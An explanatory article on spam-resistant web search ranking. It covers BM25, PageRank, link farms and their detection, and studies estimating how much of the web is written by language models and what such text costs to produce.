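# Spam-resistant ranking: links, trusted sources and novelty as answers to machine-generated content

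## How search engines rank pages, and what cheap text changes

A web search engine takes a few words from a user, called the query, and returns a list of web pages ordered by how useful they are likely to be. Before the query arrives, a program called a crawler has already fetched copies of pages by following links from one page to the next, and the engine has stored their words in an index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages that contain each word. The engine searches this index instead of the live web.

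For most queries that list is very long, and few people read far down it. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* cites research in which users asked for only the first page of results on 85% of queries, and clicked only the first three to five links. The order therefore decides which pages get readers. Readers bring money, so people have tried to manipulate the order for about as long as search engines have existed. Spam-resistant ranking tries to order pages in a way that withstands this manipulation. Its newest difficulty is machine-generated content, which is text that a program, today mostly a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, writes with little or no human work per page.

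*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) describes ranking as a combination of two kinds of evidence, relevance and authority. Relevance is how well a page fits the query, so the engine can compute it only once it has the query. Authority is the page's general standing, which is the same for every query, so the engine can compute it in advance. If a hospital's leaflet and a stranger's blog post fit the words "kidney stone pain" equally well, the engine has to use authority to rank one above the other.

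### Scoring relevance

The simplest way to score relevance is to count words, and BM25 is the standard formula for doing it. A page's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the page's length, A is the average length of pages in the index, and IDF is a weight that grows with the word's rarity, so "kidney" has far more weight than "the". The constants k₁ and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, on a page of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1.0 times its weight to the score, two contribute 1.38, ten contribute 1.96, and further repetition can never raise this above 2.2. The length term lowers the scores of long pages filled with every possible keyword.

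BM25 cannot connect "car won't start" with "dead battery", but a dense retriever can. It is a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Its makers train it on pairs of queries and matching passages until the two lists in each pair are close together. The engine computes a list for every page ahead of time, then ranks pages by how close their lists are to the query's. Repeating a keyword does little to raise a page's score, but fluent text on the right subject scores well whether or not any of it is true. With both BM25 and dense retrieval, the author of a page controls all the text used to score it.

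### The kinds of spam

Content spam makes a page seem more relevant to a search than it is. Castillo and Davison list its classic forms as repeating popular search terms, dumping unrelated words on a page so that it matches many queries, weaving spam phrases into a copied article, and stitching together scraps of other people's pages. Link spam raises a page's standing, because engines treat a link as a sign of approval. Spammers buy links, drop them into blog comments, or build link farms, which are groups of pages that exist to link to one another or to a target page and so raise its score. In cloaking, the server sends the crawler one page and shows human visitors another. Until about 2005, a spammer could also redirect the crawler from his page to a reputable site. Engines treated the two addresses as copies of one page and sometimes listed the spammer's.

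Automatically generated text used to be recognizable. Spirin and Han describe spam sites whose pages had nearly identical word counts, and text with improbable sequences of words. One classifier built on such features detected 86.2% of spam pages and correctly classified 97.8% of the rest. Text from a language model has few of these traces because its sentences are grammatical and don't match any existing page phrase for phrase.

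### What a fake costs and what it earns

A ranking signal resists spam only while it costs more to fake than a high rank earns. If a page costs c to make, draws v visits over its life and earns r per visit, it is profitable when v × r is greater than c. Castillo and Davison report that spammers in 2005 earned commissions of a few dollars per sale on Amazon or eBay and about $6 per sale of Viagra, but sales were so rare that a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable.

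To test a detector in *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) had language models rewrite about 15 pages on each of 1,172 websites. Their model budget was $300, or less than 2 cents a page. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that a human-written article costs hundreds of dollars. The table assumes advertising income of $5 per thousand views, which is only illustrative, as real rates vary widely.

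| Source of the text | Cost per page | Views needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writer | $200 | 40,000 |
| Early content farm (a publisher of many cheap pages for search traffic) | $0.50 | 100 |
| Language model | $0.017 | about 4 |

The spammer does not have to know which page will succeed, because a thousand machine-written pages cost $17 and a single one that draws 10,000 views brings in $50. A filter that removes 99% of such pages raises the break-even point from about 4 views to about 340, still a tiny fraction of what the professional article needs. A fall in advertising income does not favour the careful publisher either. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) suggests that the machine-written answers Google now places above every other result reduce publishers' revenue. If r halves, the $200 article needs 80,000 views and the 2-cent page needs 7.

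The calculation leaves out hosting, domain names and links, whose prices a language model does not lower directly. Spammers find ways around those costs too. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject such as eggs, and together they held more than 290,000 posts. At 2 cents or less per post, the text would have cost under $6,000. Another 32 sites carried no advertising and linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to sites seeking a higher rank. Spammers can also reuse old domains, which come with an existing reputation. Of 1,669 machine-written sites in Bing's results whose domains dated from before 2023, a third had been parked or idle before someone put them back into use.

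### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of how much of the web was machine-generated in 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers counted different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted pages of any age in any language. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, counted English pages of any age. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted newly published websites. Graphite counted newly published articles, and He and Govindan judged whole sites. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, and the others used Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web.

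| Study | Sample | Detector and errors | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022; it caught 72.5% of machine-written English test texts and 36% of non-English ones | 24% of all pages, 33% of English-only pages, after correction for errors |
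| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram; flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% of pages; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English text from new websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, the best performer in their own comparison | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks; each flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of older articles and missed under 2% of test articles on average | 50% of new articles |
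| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 15 pages each, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars, pooled over each site; 0.12% false alarms, about 2% misses on older models | 21% of sites first archived in 2026 |

Page age explains much of the spread in these estimates. The web keeps its old pages, and those written before ChatGPT cannot be its work. Bestvater and colleagues got 10% for a whole crawl and 35% after excluding its old pages, though the higher figure rests on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date. Graphite counts only articles and lists, which publishers would most want to produce cheaply. It finds that the machine-generated share of these has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages is rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true because the stock of pages takes years to catch up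 with what people are adding.

Detector errors can also make the measured share of machine-written pages too high or too low. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, then a flagged share q corresponds to a true share of (q − e) / (s − e). With the English error rates of Visokay and colleagues, 8% flagged corresponds to a true share of about 5%, and 27% to about 33%. Their actual model is more elaborate and lets the error rates vary with the kind of page. The same correction would raise the 10% of Bestvater and colleagues only to about 13%, far short of 33%, although both teams used the same archive and the same open detector. The teams set the detector's threshold differently, and Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and dropped pages with little text. Those choices probably explain much of the remaining gap, but a gap this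 wide is a reason to treat any single figure with caution.

Detectors also become outdated. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so their 21% is a lower bound. A commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small trial, but it cost more than $1 to check each site, while writing such a site costs about 26 cents.

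None of these figures measures spam. Many honest businesses use language models to write their pages, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine-written text and factual errors. The distribution of this text across sites is more informative. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and standing of the sites linking to them. Among the 900 or so best-linked domains, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the least-linked group. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explained almost none of the gap. Links evidently still carry some information, but the best-linked domains are mostly platforms and old institutions, which had little to gain from mass-produced pages.

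Machine-written text makes up a smaller share of search results than of new articles. He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and classed 13.6% of the 18,169 sites they could judge as mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the questions, and Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 against 11. Google may demote machine-written text more. In Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the Surfer detector flagged 14% of the articles that Google listed for 31,493 search terms in June 2025, and 7% of those in first place. Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles, so the true shares may be nearer 10% and 3%. The share is no lower among the sources cited by chatbots that search the web. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026)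 put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and the Pangram detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as machine-written.

### Who vouches for a page, and what it adds

If text costs almost nothing to produce, a search engine has to rank pages by something that is still hard to get, such as endorsements. It can use links from other sites, distance from sites that people have picked by hand, or reports from readers. A spammer can publish a million pages and still not get a university to link to one of them. But endorsements on the web often come from other pages, and a spammer who can make one page for 2 cents can make ten thousand more to endorse it. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, which means gaining influence by creating many fake identities. How well endorsements work therefore depends on which pages the engine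 starts counting from.

A search engine can also rank a page by how much it adds to the pages already indexed. Dolezal and colleagues give some reason to try this, since the machine-written sites in their sample were on average 33% more alike in meaning than the others. Rewarding novelty would make it unprofitable to publish yet another rewording of the same article. But it would also reward made-up facts, because they appear nowhere else, and demote pages that repeat sound medical advice, which may be what the reader needs.

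## PageRank (1998): counting links as votes

In 1997 the leading web search engines still ranked pages mostly by the words on them, and the results were often poor. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), by the Stanford doctoral students Sergey Brin and Larry Page, gave two examples to explain why they had built their own engine. A search for "Bill Clinton" on one popular engine put a joke of the day first, and only one of the four top commercial engines returned its own search page in the first ten results for its own name. Brin and Page's prototype, Google, had an index of 24 million pages. It ordered results partly by PageRank, which scores a page by its incoming links.

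The idea of counting links came from scholarship, where people had long judged a paper's influence by counting its citations. A link resembles a citation, and some search engines already counted links. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Page, Brin and their Stanford colleagues Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, explained why a plain count works badly on the web. Reviewers check academic papers before publication, but anyone could put up a web page at no cost, and a simple program could create huge numbers of pages to inflate a count. A plain count also gives a link from the home page of Yahoo, then the web's best-known directory, the same value as a link from a page that nobody reads, whereas PageRank gives the Yahoo link far more weight.

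Others had already tried ranking by links. Yanhong (Robin) Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search engine Baidu, applied for a patent, *Hypertext document retrieval system and method*, in February 1997. *Beyond Relevance Ranking* (Li and Rafsky, 1997) described RankDex, the engine he built on this method, which covered about 5.3 million pages. RankDex ignored a page's own words. It compared the query with the wording of every link pointing to the page and added up the matches, which Li and Rafsky called voting. They argued correctly that stuffing a page with keywords would therefore gain its author nothing, but a link's weight did not depend on who had made it, so a spammer could repeat links instead.

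### The random surfer and the formula

A page's PageRank is the share of time that a "random surfer" would spend on it in the long run. The surfer starts on a random web page and keeps clicking random links, never going back, but now and then gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. The damping factor, d, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85, so the surfer follows between five and six links on average before each jump.

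In a web of N pages, the score of a page X is

PR(X) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T₁)/n₁ + PR(T₂)/n₂ + …).

Here T₁, T₂, … are the pages that link to X, and n₁, n₂, … are the numbers of links on those pages. The first term is the score X gets from random jumps, even if no page links to it. The rest comes from links. Each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, so adding links makes each share smaller without increasing the total.

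Page's patent, *Method for node ranking in a linked database* (2001), filed in January 1998, gives the formula in this form. Brin and Page wrote the first term as 1 − d, without dividing by N, so the scores add up to the number of pages, not to one as they stated. They also described d as the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in the formula that chance is 1 − d. Neither slip affects the order of the pages.

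The jumps keep the surfer from getting trapped. Suppose two pages link only to each other, and a third page links to one of them. A surfer who never jumped would enter the pair and never leave, and over many clicks the pair would accumulate score from the pages that lead to it. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* calls such a trap a rank sink.

### A web of three pages

Take a web in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With a damping factor of 0.85, each page gets (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05 from random jumps, and the formula becomes

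A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B).

Every score depends on another score, so the computer starts from a guess and improves it. Page suggested giving every page 1/N at the start, here 0.333. The computer puts these values into the right-hand sides, gets new scores, and repeats the process with those.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
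| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 15 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

In round 1, C receives half of A's vote and all of B's, so its score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475. A's only incoming link is from C, so C's higher score raises A's to 0.454 in round 2. C's score drops in the same round because B's fell in round 1. The swings get smaller, and by round 15 the scores no longer change in the third decimal place.

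C outranks B because A splits its vote equally between them and B's only link goes to C. B and C each get 0.05 from jumps and 0.165 from A. These add up to B's whole score, but C gets another 0.183 from B. A and B each have exactly one incoming link, so a plain count would rank them equal. But A scores 0.388 and B only 0.215, because A gets the whole vote of C, the highest-scoring page, while B gets half of A's vote.

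Page used the same small web in his patent to show the effect of damping. Without jumps, the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the surfer jumps half the time, they are about 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38. More frequent jumps bring the scores closer to equal and weaken the influence of all links, honest or not.

### Pages without links, and the cost of computing

A page with no outgoing links doesn't pass its score on, so some of the total disappears in every round. Such pages were very common in the Stanford data because the crawler had fetched 24 million pages but had seen links to another 51 million that it had not yet visited, and the data contained no outgoing links for those 51 million. Page and his colleagues removed these pages before the calculation. Removing one page can leave another without outgoing links, so they repeated the step a few times. Once the scores had settled, they put the pages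 back and ran as many extra rounds as the removal had taken, because otherwise some of the pages would have had a score of zero.

The whole calculation took about five hours on an ordinary workstation, far less than building the index of words. With 322 million links, the scores settled in about 52 rounds of about six minutes each. With half as many links, they settled in about 45 rounds. Damping also helps here, because each round leaves at most 85% of the previous error, however large the web is. After 52 rounds, at most about 0.02% of the initial error remains.

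### Anchor text

PageRank gives a page the same score for every query, so it cannot show what the page is about. Google relied on the page's own words and on anchor text, the clickable words in a link, for that. Most search engines of the time credited anchor text to the page containing the link. Google also credited it to the page the link pointed to, and its first index held anchor text from more than 259 million links.

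Anchor text, the words other people use to link to a page, often describes the page better than its own text does. Jon Kleinberg pointed out in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* that Honda and Toyota had no reason to put the phrase "automobile manufacturers" on their home pages, and that several of the big search engines did not use the term "search engine" on theirs. Anchor text supplies the missing words. It also let Google list things it could not read, such as images, and pages it had never fetched. As a result, Google could return a page that had never existed, as long as someone had linked to it.

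To rank pages for a one-word query, Google counted how often the word occurred in the title, anchor text, URL, large print and ordinary print. Each kind of occurrence had its own weight, and repetition beyond a certain number did not raise the score. For longer queries, Google also gave more weight to words that stood close together. It then combined the text score with PageRank, though Brin and Page did not publish how. They wrote that they had designed the combination so that no single factor could have too much influence.

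Anchor text also had a weakness, because it let strangers decide which queries a page would match. During the 2004 presidential election, bloggers agreed to link to George W. Bush's home page with the words "miserable failure", and it became the first result for that phrase in several search engines. Castillo and Davison call this a link bomb. PageRank offered little protection against it, because many pages already linked to the target and it lacked only the matching anchor text.

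### What the Stanford group tested

Brin and Page reported from their own experience that Google gave better results than the major commercial engines for most searches. Both Stanford papers acknowledge that they contain no user study, and they offer examples instead. In a version of the engine that searched only the titles of 16 million pages and sorted the matches by PageRank, the query "University" returned a list of leading universities, while AltaVista, a popular engine of the day, returned what looked like random university pages. A search for "wolverine" led to Wolverine Access, the administrative system that students at the University of Michigan used. For "bill clinton" the full engine returned several pages from the White House, which most commercial engines missed. These examples give the claim some support, but the authors chose them.

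A more rigorous test used Stanford University's web pages. A crawler started from a single address and had to fetch the most-linked pages as early as possible, knowing only the links it had already seen. It did better when it chose its next page by PageRank than by the number of known links, even though success was measured by the number of links. The authors thought that plain counting got stuck in local clusters such as the computer science department's pages. The experiment is good evidence that PageRank estimates a page's standing among people who make links, but it did not measure the pages' quality or include anyone trying to cheat.

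The group also compared PageRank with records of what people read, taken from shared servers that stored copies of requested pages. About 2.6 million pages appeared in both sets of data. The group considered the records too messy for a proper statistical comparison, but noticed that pornographic sites had many readers and low PageRank, presumably because people did not want to link to them from their own pages. Because links are public, PageRank measures what people are willing to recommend openly, which can differ a good deal from what they read.

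### The case that PageRank would be hard to manipulate

Page and his co-authors argued that PageRank resists spam but did not test this. Page's patent notes that a site's designer controls the words on his own pages but has no direct control over links from other people's sites. If the engine ignores links within a site, or gives them less weight, the designer can do little to raise his own score. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* adds that a page can rise only if an important page links to it, or a great many unimportant ones do. The paper considered the risk of spammers buying links on important sites "well under control since it costs money", but buying links later became a business, as the SAPE network shows.

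The boldest claims applied to a personalised form of PageRank, in which the bored surfer always jumps to one chosen page instead of to any page on the web. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* calls this form "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", and Brin and Page made a similar claim for jumps to a single page or a small group of pages. Ranking by distance from trusted sites grew out of this idea. But in most of their experiments the surfer could land anywhere, a choice the group called "very democratic" because it gave every page some value merely for existing. The group knew that this version scored copyright notices, disclaimers and mailing-list archives too high, because so many closely related pages linked to one another. The mailing-list problem went away when the researchers sent every jump to the home page of Netscape or to that of the computer scientist John McCarthy.

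They proposed a compromise in which the surfer would jump to the front page of any web server. They conceded that somebody could still cheat by setting up many servers that all pointed to one site. Google dropped these qualifications after it became a company. On *Our Search*, a page on its website in December 2002, it explained links as votes, praised the web's "uniquely democratic nature" and assured readers that its automated methods made human tampering "extremely difficult".

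Many people outside the company came to believe something similar. In the *Fortune* article *What ever happened to PageRank?*, Weintraub (2011) reasoned that PageRank ought to stop spam before it started, because bloggers, news organisations and companies do not link to it. "Only spam links to spam", he wrote. He was puzzled that sites that copied articles often appeared above the originals.

Even if his premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. Under the ordinary formula, a spam page gets a small score from random jumps and can pass on 85% of it. Enough spam pages that link only to other spam can therefore produce a high rank, which is how link farms work. The premise is also doubtful, since spammers can get links on respectable sites by paying for them or posting comments. PageRank also doesn't use the text of a page, so it cannot identify which of two identical articles is the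 original. Castillo and Davison cite a study of 100 million pages in which 11 of the 20 pages with the highest PageRank had got there by manipulating links.

### What the votes assume

Treating links as votes makes sense if people create the links, if doing so takes some effort, and if a link expresses a judgement of the page it points to. The early papers give reasons to doubt all three conditions.

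Kleinberg argued that someone who links to a page has in some measure conferred authority on it, and that the web's links hold a great deal of human judgement that no analysis of text can recover. But he also noted that many links only help readers get around a site, and that others are paid advertisements. The highest PageRank scores of July 1996 seem to support this second point. The top page, at 11,589 times the average score, was the download page for Netscape's browser, and the top fifteen also included pages from the makers of a visitor counter and of a program for website statistics. Webmasters probably linked to these pages because they used the products or displayed the badges, and few can have been judging the pages as sources of information.

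Kleinberg's own method, HITS, deals with part of this by discarding links within a site. It takes about 200 results for a query from an ordinary search engine and adds pages that link to them or that they link to, which usually gives between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. Each page then gets an authority score, which is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and a hub score, which is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. This suits subjects in which the leading sites avoid linking to one another, as rival car makers do, because pages that link to all of them still raise their authority scores. But HITS is no safer against spam, because a page's hub score depends on links that its own author writes. A spammer can make a page that links to twenty famous sites and to his own site, which then gains authority from the page's high hub score.

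Links were also doubtful evidence of effort from the start. The Stanford group had warned that a simple program could produce huge numbers of pages, and Castillo and Davison say that people can create links essentially for free. An honest stranger's attention was harder to get, but the formula has no term for it. A writer on the blog Freedom to Tinker defended Google against the complaint that web authors had spoiled its rankings by linking with Google in mind. He argued that Google is by nature a voting scheme that adds up the preferences web authors express. This is a fair defence of a link bomb, where real people placed the links, but it is much weaker when one person owns thousands of the pages that vote, because the web has no register of voters.

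Brin and Page considered text that no person had written, by which they meant things like log files and database output. In an appendix on the growth of the web, they reasoned that people can type or speak only a finite amount, so indexing all of it would become easier as computers improved. They granted that "there could be an infinite amount of machine generated content", but thought an index of human writing would still be tremendously useful. They did not explain how a search engine would tell human writing from machine output.

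## Link farms: how cheap pages become rank

PageRank gives every page a small score even if nothing links to it, so a spammer can create a thousand worthless pages and combine their scores by linking them all to the one page that earns him money. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best way to arrange the links. The two Stanford computer scientists did not think publishing this would help spammers, who in their experience already used every technique in the paper.

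### The best farm

The farm has one target page, which the spammer wants searchers to find, and k helper pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. Each helper links only to the target, which links to all the helpers and no other pages. Let c be the damping factor, N the number of pages on the web, and L the score that arrives through links on other people's pages, such as links the spammer has left in blog comments.

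The target splits its score T equally among the helpers, so each helper has the score

H = (1 − c)/N + c × T/k.

The target collects its own share of the random jumps, the outside score and everything the helpers pass on:

T = (1 − c)/N + c × L + c × k × H.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

T = [c × L + (1 − c)(c × k + 1)/N] / (1 − c²).

With c = 0.85, no outside links and 1,000 helpers, T is 460/N. The average page scores 1/N, so the target has 460 times the average score. Each helper has 0.54 times the average. The farm's 1,001 pages together have the same score as 1,001 average pages, so the farm only concentrates score that its pages get for existing.

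Without its links back to the helpers, the target would score only 128 times the average. A surfer at the target needs two clicks to return to it, and the chance that he makes both before he jumps away is 0.85², or 0.72. Each visit therefore leads to another 0.72 visits on average, those lead to 0.52 more, and so on, for a total of 3.6 visits counting the first. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement gives the target a higher score. A link from one helper to another lengthens the way back, and a link to an honest site lets the surfer leave the farm.

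Each additional helper page adds about 0.46 of an average page's score, regardless of its content or the farm's size. The price of rank therefore falls in proportion to the price of pages. By the formula, about 25,200 helpers would match the score that put Netscape's download page first in 1996, and a language model could write their text for about $430, at 1.7 cents a page. The top pages on today's much larger web probably score further above the average.

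Links from outside the farm help too. A link from a page with 100 times the average score and 50 outgoing links is worth as much to the spammer as 13 helpers. One outside link also lets the crawler find the entire farm, because the target links to every helper. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that the only limits on a farm's size are the costs of domain registration, hosting, hardware and the spammer's time.

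### Alliances and paid links

Spammers can gain more by cooperating. When two farms with 1,000 helpers each work separately, each target scores 460 times the average. If the targets link only to each other instead of back to their helpers, each scores 851 times the average. In a separate farm, the helpers hold more than half of the total score, which does the spammer no good. Without links from the targets, each helper drops to the minimum of 0.15 times the average, and the targets share the rest.

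In a larger alliance, the pattern of links determines which farms gain. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina took four farms with 100 helpers each and computed the scores for all 1,606 ways of linking the targets so that a surfer could get from any one to any other. A target could score from 32 to 165 times the average, compared with about 46 times on its own. When they joined ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 helpers in a ring, the largest farm's score fell, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying.

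Some of these alliances were already commercial in 2005, with clients paying a service provider. A farm owner does not need his own product, since he can link his helper pages to anyone who pays. The buyer may see such a link as ordinary advertising, but its value comes almost entirely from the score it passes on rather than the readers it brings.

### Farms in real rankings

Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004) showed in *Ranking the Web Frontier* how far farms had already distorted the web's network of links. The three IBM researchers crawled more than a billion pages and computed PageRank for the first 100 million, using a model in which a surfer could jump at random to any page. Manipulated pages took 11 of the top 20 places. All 11 were pornographic and had apparently got there by the same method, with many pages linking to a single one, sometimes through intermediate pages that each collected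 part of the score. When the researchers let the surfer jump only to two sites they trusted, Microsoft's and Yahoo's, the top 1,000 contained no pornography.

Link farming was especially effective in the crawl that Eiron and colleagues studied. The crawler had seen links to billions of pages that it had not yet fetched, and a surfer who reached one of those pages could only jump to a random page. Random jumps therefore accounted for about 82% of the score instead of the usual 15%, and farms get their score from jumps. When they scored whole hosts, meaning everything under one name such as www.example.com, the share fell to 17%. A host also gets the same score from jumps whether it has ten pages or a million. They judged only 14 of the top 100 hosts questionable. But spammers had begun to fake hosts as well, and one pornography company had 1,442,013 host names under a single domain.

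These were the researchers' own rankings, and nobody outside Google could check whether its results were as bad. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) write in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* that, to their knowledge, Google never used the version of PageRank with jumps to any page for web search, partly because it was so easy to spam. If so, the farm formula describes the published algorithm better than the one spammers faced, though spammers evidently still thought farms were worth building.

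A group of sites can also improve its ranking without concentrating its score on one target. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López tested this on a crawl of 16 million Spanish pages (*Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, AIRWeb, 2005). They merged the pages of each site, which left 310,486 sites with about three million links between them. They picked 242 sites from the directory of an agency that certifies quality, changed the links among them in their copy of the data, and recomputed the scores. The table gives the group's average position, where 0 is the lowest-ranked site in the data and 1 is the highest.

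| Links among the 242 sites | Average position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Those that really existed | 0.77 |
| Added links in a ring | 0.93 |
| Added links around one central site | 0.96 |
| Each site links to about ten others, chosen at random | 0.985 |
| Each site links to all the others | 0.99 |

Ten links per site raised ranks nearly as much as 241 did. The gain is so large because scores are very unequal. In an artificial web of about 106,000 pages that the same researchers generated, the bottom half of the pages held only a tenth of the total score, so a modest rise in score moved a page past most of the others. They also linked up groups of 100 pages from different levels of that web. The lowest group moved into the top 10%, while pages that already had many links gained little. Baeza-Yates and colleagues proved that, in general, collusion can multiply a group's total score by at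 most about 6.7, and that the factor shrinks as the group's share of outside links grows. So collusion is most useful to sites that nobody links to, as is the case for almost any new spam site.

### Why a better formula is not enough

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that the problem extends beyond PageRank to other ways of counting links. They considered symmetric reputation measures, whose scores depend only on the pattern of links, so renaming the pages changes nothing. PageRank with jumps to any page is one of these. According to the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman, their theorem shows that every symmetric measure is in principle open to a Sybil attack.

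Farach-Colton and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related result. Suppose a spammer copies the whole web, page for page and link for link, so that the copies link only to one another. There are now two identical webs with no links between them. Links alone cannot distinguish the original from the copy, so a symmetric measure that uses only links has to give each web half of the total score. The spammer gets his half without buying or hacking any existing pages, and his copy of a famous newspaper ranks as high as the newspaper itself.

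The paper treats ranking as a game in which the spammer makes new pages for free but must pay to take over old ones. It measures spam resistance by how much the spammer must pay per unit of rank. PageRank has a resistance of zero when its random jumps can land on any page, as does Kleinberg's HITS. To raise it above zero, a search engine has to treat some pages differently from the start, for example by trusting a few that it knows to be honest.

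Copying the whole web is not a practical attack, because no crawler would fetch all of the copy and search engines discard duplicates. But the proof still rules out any formula that could tell the two webs apart from links alone. The engine can use other evidence to separate them, most obviously the text and age of the pages. Both are less safe than they were in 2005, since a language model can reword each copied page and a spammer can buy old domains.

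### Detecting farms and discounting links

Search engines have therefore tried to recognize farms and take away the rank they gain. The simplest clue is regularity, because a program usually builds the farm and may give thousands of helper pages the same number of links. Dennis Fetterly and colleagues counted how many pages had each number of links and found that most of the web follows a smooth curve. Where too many pages had the same number to fit the curve, the great majority were spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that this test often misses the irregular farms that more sophisticated spammers build.

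Another test compares the total score of a group of pages with the score that reaches it from outside. The ratio can rise to about 6.7 in a group that keeps its score circulating among its own pages, as allied targets do. But bloggers who often cite one another also produce a high ratio, so the test can only identify suspected link farms.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also helped develop a test that follows from the farm formula. It computes each page's score twice, the second time with random jumps only to pages known to be honest. A farm's target loses most of its score in the second calculation, while a page with good outside links loses little. In the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index of 31 million sites, the test picked out 25,000, of which about 95% were the targets of very large farms. This percentage does not measure how many farms the test missed.

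*SpamRank*, by András Benczúr and colleagues in the AIRWeb volume, tests where a page's score comes from. An honest page usually gets its score from a few important pages and many minor ones, in much the same proportions as on the web as a whole, while a farm's helper pages are all alike. The test also penalized honest pages that blogs and mailing lists often cited. More importantly, Benczúr and colleagues acknowledged that it assumes spammers have a limited budget and will not bother to imitate the unimportant parts of the web. They accepted that no automatic test of links could expose a perfect copy of the whole web.

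Engines can also ignore a link. In early 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search agreed with makers of blogging software on nofollow, a label in a page's code marking a link that engines should not count as an endorsement. Blog software could add it to every link in a comment, so that spam comments would no longer improve a spammer's ranking. Many bloggers disliked the idea because it also discounts honest commenters' links, and Mishne, Carmel and Lempel noted that even Yahoo's own search blog had not yet adopted it. Nofollow does not work against link farms, because their owners leave it off. Google also requires it, or a similar label, on paid links, but buyers who want rank pay for links without one.

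In April 2012 Google launched Penguin, an update that lowered the rank of sites with manipulated links. Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3.1% of English queries. A site that Penguin had demoted had to clean up its links and then wait for Google to run the program again, which could take more than a year. Penguin also made a new kind of sabotage possible, because anyone could buy bad links to a competitor's site. In September 2016 Google made Penguin a permanent part of its ranking system, and since then it has mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the site they point to. This protects sites from sabotage, but it also means that a spammer whose link farm fails loses only the money spent on it, and farms have been getting cheaper to build.

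### What fluent text changes

Many link farms used to be recognizable from the text on their helper pages, but a language model can make each helper look like a small site about gardening or car repair. But the links are still there, and the test that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina helped develop works just as well whatever text the pages contain, as long as few honest sites link to the farm.

But the spammer can also use cheap pages to hide the links. In *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a blogger on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable objected that good link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another and instead got links from as many pages as possible. The blogger had read little more than the paper's introduction, but the point is good. To avoid detection, such a spammer gives up the best arrangement of links and so needs more pages to reach the same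 score. The table uses the formula to show how many helpers a target needs to reach 460 times the average score, and what their text costs at the two lower prices used earlier, for a content farm and a language model.

| Arrangement | Helpers needed | Text at $0.50 a page | Text at $0.017 a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and helpers link to each other | 1,000 | $500 | $17 |
| Helpers link to the target, which does not link back | 3,607 | $1,800 | $61 |
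| As above, and each helper also links to nine honest sites | 36,067 | $18,000 | $613 |

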